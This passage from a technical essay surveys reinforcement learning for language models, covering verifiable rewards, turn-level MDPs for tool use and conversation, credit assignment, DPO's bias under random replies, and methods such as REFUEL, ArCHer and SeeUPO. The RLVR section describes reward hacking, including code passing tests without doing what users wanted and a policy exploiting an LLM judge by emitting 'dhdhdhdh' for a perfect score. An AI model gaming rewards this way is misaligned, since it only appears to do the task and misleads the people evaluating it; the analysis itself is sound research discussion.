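They call the two-word task "bandit-like" because it has very few token-level steps. The bandit formulation of RLHF doesn't make the task easier in this way, because it removes the intermediate states only from the notation. Training still has to search for a good response, and RL seems to be good for that search when there is no environment to explore.

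### What verifiable rewards change

In August 2024, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain at production scale. The obstacle was the reward, because it is hard to objectively score a summary, a joke or a program translated from Java to Python. This assessment was soon out of date. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o1 later that year, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, became a standard part of training.

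Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes RLVR as a major new stage that took over much of the computing power once meant for pretraining. He explains the difference from RLHF in the same terms as the 2024 post, saying that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are short stages, whereas RLVR training can go on for much longer because its rewards are objective and can't be gamed. This resolves the complaint about the reward only for problems with checkable answers, and Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF.

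"Can't be gamed" is also too strong. A checker that compares final answers will reject a nonsensical answer, but it can reward a lucky guess or a solution whose errors cancel out. A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, Karpathy had been more skeptical in August 2025, when he called reward functions "super sus" and doubted that they suit intellectual problem solving. He still expected RL fine-tuning to grow substantially and considered it better than supervised fine-tuning.

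Two months later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called RL "terrible", though better than everything that came before it. This time he objected to how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a math problem and three succeed. Training then makes every token in those three more probable, including the tokens in any wrong steps. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long attempt yields only one number.

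The picture leaves out the other 97 attempts. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, each success has an advantage of 0.97 and each failure −0.03. If a wrong turn occurs in one of the successes and 50 of the failures, its total weight is $0.97-50\times0.03=-0.53$, and training makes it less probable. But if a harmless habit occurs in two of the successes and 50 of the failures, its total is $+0.44$, and training reinforces it even though it doesn't help. Karpathy is right about the noise, which is severe when successes are this rare. The same noise would occur in Go, where the result of a game is also a single number.

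According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in September 2026 that training on a verdict of right or wrong has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes a model match every token of the training text, he argued, so irrelevant details obscure the important ones, whereas the verdict contains less information but only about what matters.

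Scoring the intermediate steps could reduce the noise, but it would bring back the problem Karpathy originally objected to. In the Patel interview, he says that labs use language models to judge partial solutions, and that a policy can train against such a judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He describes a case in which the reward suddenly jumped to the maximum. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had never seen in training and scored as perfect. The step counts are rough impressions, and in his 2024 post Karpathy allowed RLHF more steps. The example still shows that verifiable rewards avoid the problem of a learned proxy only if they are not combined with a learned judge.

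RLVR does not by itself give the model an environment to interact with. Lambert's lecture describes it as the same algorithms with a different source of reward. The prompt still comes from a dataset, the model still writes everything after it, and the checker scores the response only after the last token, so the model cannot read the result and respond. Karpathy's review calls math and code puzzles "environments", meaning collections of problems with a checker. In August 2025, he used the word for digital spaces in which a model acts and sees the consequences, and named these as a promising next step. A math problem becomes an environment in this second sense only when the model receives new information from outside before it finishes, as when it runs a program and has to read the output.

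## Conversations and tool use, where the environment responds

When a model reads the output of a program it ran, a reply from a user or a page from a website, some of the text after the prompt comes from outside the model. The next state then depends on that text, which may be random.

The whole episode can no longer be a single action, because the model can't choose its second message before reading the reply to its first. One could restore the bandit formulation by defining the action as a complete plan that specifies a second message for every possible reply. But language models don't write such plans, and each episode would test only the branch for the reply the model received.

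### The turn-level MDP

The usual alternative is a turn-level MDP, in which each message from the model is one action. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) defines one for conversations. The state $s_k$ is the transcript before the model's $k$-th message, and the action $a_k$ is that message. The user's reply $o_k$ follows a distribution $P(\cdot\mid s_k,a_k)$, and the next state is $s_{k+1}=(s_k,a_k,o_k)$. After $K$ messages from the model, the conversation $\tau$ receives one reward, $R(\tau)$. With $K=1$, this is the bandit formulation.

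The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) instead describes such tasks as partially observable, meaning that the model observes only part of the true state and not, for example, a user's intentions or a website's database. Using the whole transcript as the state avoids this complication, because $P$ is then the probability of each reply from the environment given the transcript so far.

Suppose a user asks for the price of a product. In its first message, the model queries either the shop's website or an archive, each with probability 0.5. In its second message, it reports the result. The website returns the right page half the time and an error otherwise. The archive always returns the same, slightly outdated price. A reward model gives the episode a score of 4 if the website returns the page, 0 if it returns an error, and 3 if the price comes from the archive. The query has 30 tokens,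 the tool's reply has 200, and the final message has 50.

| | Whole episode as one action | Turn-level MDP | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| State at the last decision | The prompt | The prompt, the query and the tool's reply | The same, plus the first 49 tokens of the final message |
| Place of the tool's reply | Inside the action, although the model doesn't choose it | Between the two actions | After the last token of the query |

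### The policy gradient still works

The probability of an episode now contains the environment's probabilities as well as the model's:

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}P(o_k\mid s_k,a_k).$$

As *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the environment doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second product therefore drops out when we differentiate the logarithm, which leaves

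$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

Each message's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the turn-level and token-level MDPs still have the same gradient. The environment's probabilities cancel in importance ratios and the KL penalty because they are the same under both policies.

Training code must mask the tool's tokens. In *T2SPO* (2026), for example, the model receives these tokens as context, but the loss excludes them. An implementation could include them by mistake, because the network can assign them probabilities too. But the tool's tokens don't come from the policy, so their gradients don't average to zero. Including them would train the model to write the kind of tool output that appeared in successful episodes.

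In the price example, the average score is 2.5. A website query leads to an average score of 2, so its advantage is −0.5. The final message involves no choice, so its advantage is zero, and the rest of the episode's advantage comes from chance.

| Episode | Probability | Score | Whole-episode advantage | Query's advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, page | 0.25 | 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
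| Website, error | 0.25 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Archive | 0.50 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The true gradient for the logit of the website query is −0.25. Whole-episode advantages give this value on average, but with a variance of 0.5. With exact turn-level advantages, every sample gives −0.25. Turn-level credit therefore reduces noise, but it isn't needed to get the correct gradient on average.

*SeeUPO* is more pessimistic. It lists RLOO as having no convergence guarantee over several turns, arguing that RLOO needs an undiscounted objective and that this is hard to satisfy. But an episode with a limited number of messages and a terminal reward needs no discounting. The paper has a stronger objection to GRPO, whose baseline estimates the value of the prompt even when the conversation has moved to a much better or worse state. With clipping, this mismatch no longer averages out.

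Implementations also differ in the baseline. According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), one common version of multi-turn GRPO copies an episode's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation, which gives longer episodes more weight. If a success takes two turns and a failure takes eight, the advantages are +2 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1.

In self-play, the environment depends on $\theta$ because the same model plays both sides. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and a negotiation game. Each player's gradient covers only that player's own turns, so it treats the opponent as fixed. The paper defines a turn-level MDP but gives all of a player's turns the same advantage, so the MDP alone does not provide turn-level credit.

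### The formula for the best policy fails

For a single response, the best KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The same formula for whole episodes would be

$$p^*(\tau\mid x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and the current policy as the reference, the formula assigns a probability of 57% to querying the website and getting a page, 1% to querying the website and getting an error, and 42% to querying the archive. No policy can produce these probabilities, because a website query returns an error as often as a page. The formula has changed the probabilities of the website's replies, which the model doesn't control.

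Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give the correct solution, which works backward from the last message:

$$Q^*(s_K,a_K)=R(\tau),\qquad Q^*(s_k,a_k)=\mathbb{E}_{o_k}\big[V^*(s_{k+1})\big]\ \text{ for } k<K,$$

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}\big],\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

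The exponential formula still holds for each message, but with $Q^*$ in place of the final reward. In the example, $Q^*$ is 2 for the website and 3 for the archive, so the best policy queries the website 27% of the time. The whole-episode formula would give 58%. It averages $e^R$ over the replies instead of $R$, so it overvalues a query whose reward varies with the reply.

### DPO with random replies

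DPO relies on the sum of the best policy's log-ratios being equal to the reward minus a constant for the prompt. With random replies, an extra term appears, which *DPO Meets PPO* derives for a general MDP:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}=R(\tau)-V^*(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s_{k+1})\Big).$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state, and $s_{k+1}$ is the one that actually followed. The term is zero in every episode only if the transitions are deterministic or all possible replies lead to the same value.

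In the example, $V^*(x)$ is 2.62. When the website returns the page, the right-hand side is $4-2.62+(2-4)=-0.62$. When it returns an error, the right-hand side is $0-2.62+(2-0)=-0.62$. The two values are equal, as they should be, because the model made the same choice in both episodes. DPO omits the extra term, so it treats the lucky episode as evidence for the query and the unlucky one as evidence against it.

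These errors don't cancel. If labelers follow the reward model's scores, they choose the archive episode over a website error 95% of the time and over a successful website query 27% of the time. DPO fits the average, 61%, so it would learn to query the website 39% of the time instead of 27%. The website scores three points below the archive when it returns an error and only one point above when it returns a page, but a preference probability can't exceed 100%, so the three-point gap has too little effect on the average.

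Tool use does not always cause this problem. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic if the tool adds no randomness. A Python interpreter usually gives the same output for the same code, so Xiong and colleagues could use DPO with the interpreter's tokens masked. Their training raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 by 6.4 points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on MATH, to 51.2%. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH.

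They warn that their loss is biased if a person or another language model writes the replies. They suggest estimating the missing term with a value network, but this would bring back the kind of model that DPO was meant to avoid.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead penalizes changes in how often the policy visits each state and action, and writes the optimum as an exponential reweighting of those frequencies. This leaves one constant per step, and these constants don't cancel when two episodes have different lengths, so the method normalizes by length and gives later steps less weight. But the environment also limits which frequencies a policy can reach, so this formula has the same problem as the one for whole episodes.

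### Comparing two continuations of one conversation

A common shortcut for conversations is to train the model only on the last response and treat everything before it as the prompt. This makes the problem a contextual bandit again, but Gao and colleagues point out that another model wrote the earlier responses in the training data. The trained model may then do badly in conversations shaped by its own earlier messages.

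Their method, REFUEL, runs a conversation with the current policy $\pi_t$ up to a randomly chosen turn. It samples two different messages, $a$ and $a'$, and plays both conversations to the end. It then fits the new policy by minimizing

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_t(a'\mid s)}\Big]-\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. Both continuations start from the same state, so its unknown constant cancels. The difference between the final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the messages' Q-values.

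The squared error matters here because predicting the average minimizes it. When REFUEL compares the website with the archive, the difference in scores is +1 or −3, averaging −1. With $\eta=1$, this average gives the website the correct probability of 27%, so the random replies add noise without biasing the result.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user. REFUEL did better than DPO and other single-turn methods, especially in later turns. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations, as judged by GPT-4. This is evidence that training on the model's own conversations helps, but real users may respond less predictably than a single language model.

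### A critic that judges whole messages

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combines the message-level and token-level MDPs. A critic estimates the value of complete messages and learns from stored interactions, including those of older policies. The policy generates tokens and trains with REINFORCE, using the critic's advantage for each message as the terminal reward. Each message is in effect a single-response RLHF problem, with the critic in place of the reward model.

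A message-level critic has to carry information back over a few messages instead of hundreds of tokens. Zhou and colleagues prove error bounds for critics at both the message and token levels. The token-level bound is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum message length. With $L=64$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

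In most experiments, the policy was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters. One task was Twenty Questions, in which the model must identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each question. ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. ArCHer also reuses old interactions, whereas PPO discards its data after each update, so we can't attribute the hundredfold difference to turn-level values alone.

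Like ArCHer, the earlier method CHAI has a message-level critic, but CHAI only uses it to pick the best of five messages from a frozen model. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended with worse results, which suggests that a good critic is not enough if the model can't learn to write better messages.

### Turn-level methods in 2026

*SeeUPO* avoids a critic by treating each turn as a separate agent and updating the last turn first. The initial advantage is the episode's reward minus the group mean. After updating a turn, the method multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio of that turn's message, then moves one turn back. Earlier messages therefore get credit according to how the improved model would continue. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, this order leads to the best policy.

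The next table gives Qwen2.5-14B's average success rates (%) on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests function calling.

| Method | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| PPO | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 50.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 55.3 |

With Qwen3-14B, SeeUPO averaged 60.8% over the two benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for GRPO, the best of the other methods. The theory explains only part of this gain. The proof treats turns as separate agents, although one network writes all the messages. It also assumes that the policy depends only on the prompt and the earlier messages, which leaves out random replies from the environment. If each update is small, the ratios stay near 1 and every turn gets almost the same advantage as in GRPO, so some of the benefit may come from updating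 turns one at a time. In a further experiment, updating them in reverse order worked best.

Other methods estimate each turn's contribution more directly. *RTPO* (2026) samples several continuations from the same turn and compares their results, as VinePPO does for reasoning steps. Because the messages share a state, earlier events can't affect the comparison, but later mistakes can still lower the estimated value of a good message. *AgentOPSD* (2026) avoids extra samples by comparing the token probabilities of a teacher and a student. It combines these comparisons into evidence for each turn and credits the turn with the resulting change in the estimated chance of success.

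*T2SPO* includes a version of PPO whose critic estimates values per turn, which greatly reduces the number of steps in generalized advantage estimation. With λ = 0.95 and ten messages, the final reward has a direct weight of $0.95^9\approx0.63$ at the first message. In token-level PPO with the same λ and 200 tokens per message, its weight at the first token would be practically zero.

A turn-level advantage doesn't show which tokens in the message deserve the credit. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first fixes the credit for a message and then divides it among the message's tokens. *VETTA* trains one critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens. It centers the token-level advantages within each message before adding them to the turn-level one, so they shift credit between tokens without changing the message's average advantage.

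### Replacing the transcript with a compact state

All these methods use the full transcript as the state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) argues that this choice limits what RL can teach a model. In chess, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A player who sees the board needs to learn only once what to do there, but a model that sees only the list of moves has to discover that the sequences are equivalent.

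One proposal is to replace the history with a compact state that contains everything relevant to future decisions. For a coding agent, this could be the current code and the latest error messages, without the earlier edits. The environment, a fixed rule, or a trained model computes the next state after each action.

The simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. A wrong action sends the learner back to the start. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a network given only the previous actions had not learned it after 800,000.

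They then trained language models with GRPO on three puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Futoshiki is a number puzzle with inequality signs. One version of each model received the starting board and all moves so far, a second also received every board along the way, and a third received only the current board. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

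| Model and puzzle | Moves only | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 |

Showing the model every board (the middle column) raised the score by more than 40 points in four of the six rows, though it slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on Sudoku. Removing the history then raised the score in every row, by 3 to 46 points, even though it gave the model less information.

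Yuan and Xie also claim that compact states let RL go beyond what the starting model could do. When Qwen3-4B was trained with RL on Futoshiki, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 11% to 85% with compact states, but only from 5% to 7% when it saw just the moves. On Sudoku, the share started at 100% and fell to 98%, so the claim can be tested only on puzzles that the starting model usually fails.

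The main limitation is that the models were not allowed to reason before each move. When they were allowed to, they often worked out future boards in their own text, which would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Ordinary reasoning models can therefore construct a useful state themselves, even though their formal state is the full history. The results show that a model needs access to the current board, but not that an outside program has to supply it.

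Another experiment skipped the initial fine-tuning and replaced GRPO's advantages with the optimal policy's exact advantages. Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles from the moves alone and 64.8% from the current board. Much of the original 75-point gap on this puzzle probably came from difficulty learning from a single final reward. But on an easier version of Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 0.2% from the moves alone and 94.2% from the current board, so better credit assignment does not always make up for a poor state.

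Their theoretical results are similarly mixed. With full histories, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$, because a good policy's histories must all appear in the training data. Compact states avoid this if there are few of them, but errors in predicting the next state can add as much as $2H^3\varepsilon$ to the bound, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. For 20 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this is 16, out of a maximum total reward of 20, so the guarantee is useful only if the predictor is extremely accurate.

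The theory also assumes deterministic transitions, which suits puzzles and code editing better than conversations. A Sokoban board contains everything the player needs, but in a conversation it is hard to know which of the user's earlier remarks will matter later. A compact state that omits one of these remarks is no longer Markov, and the model may need information it can't recover.
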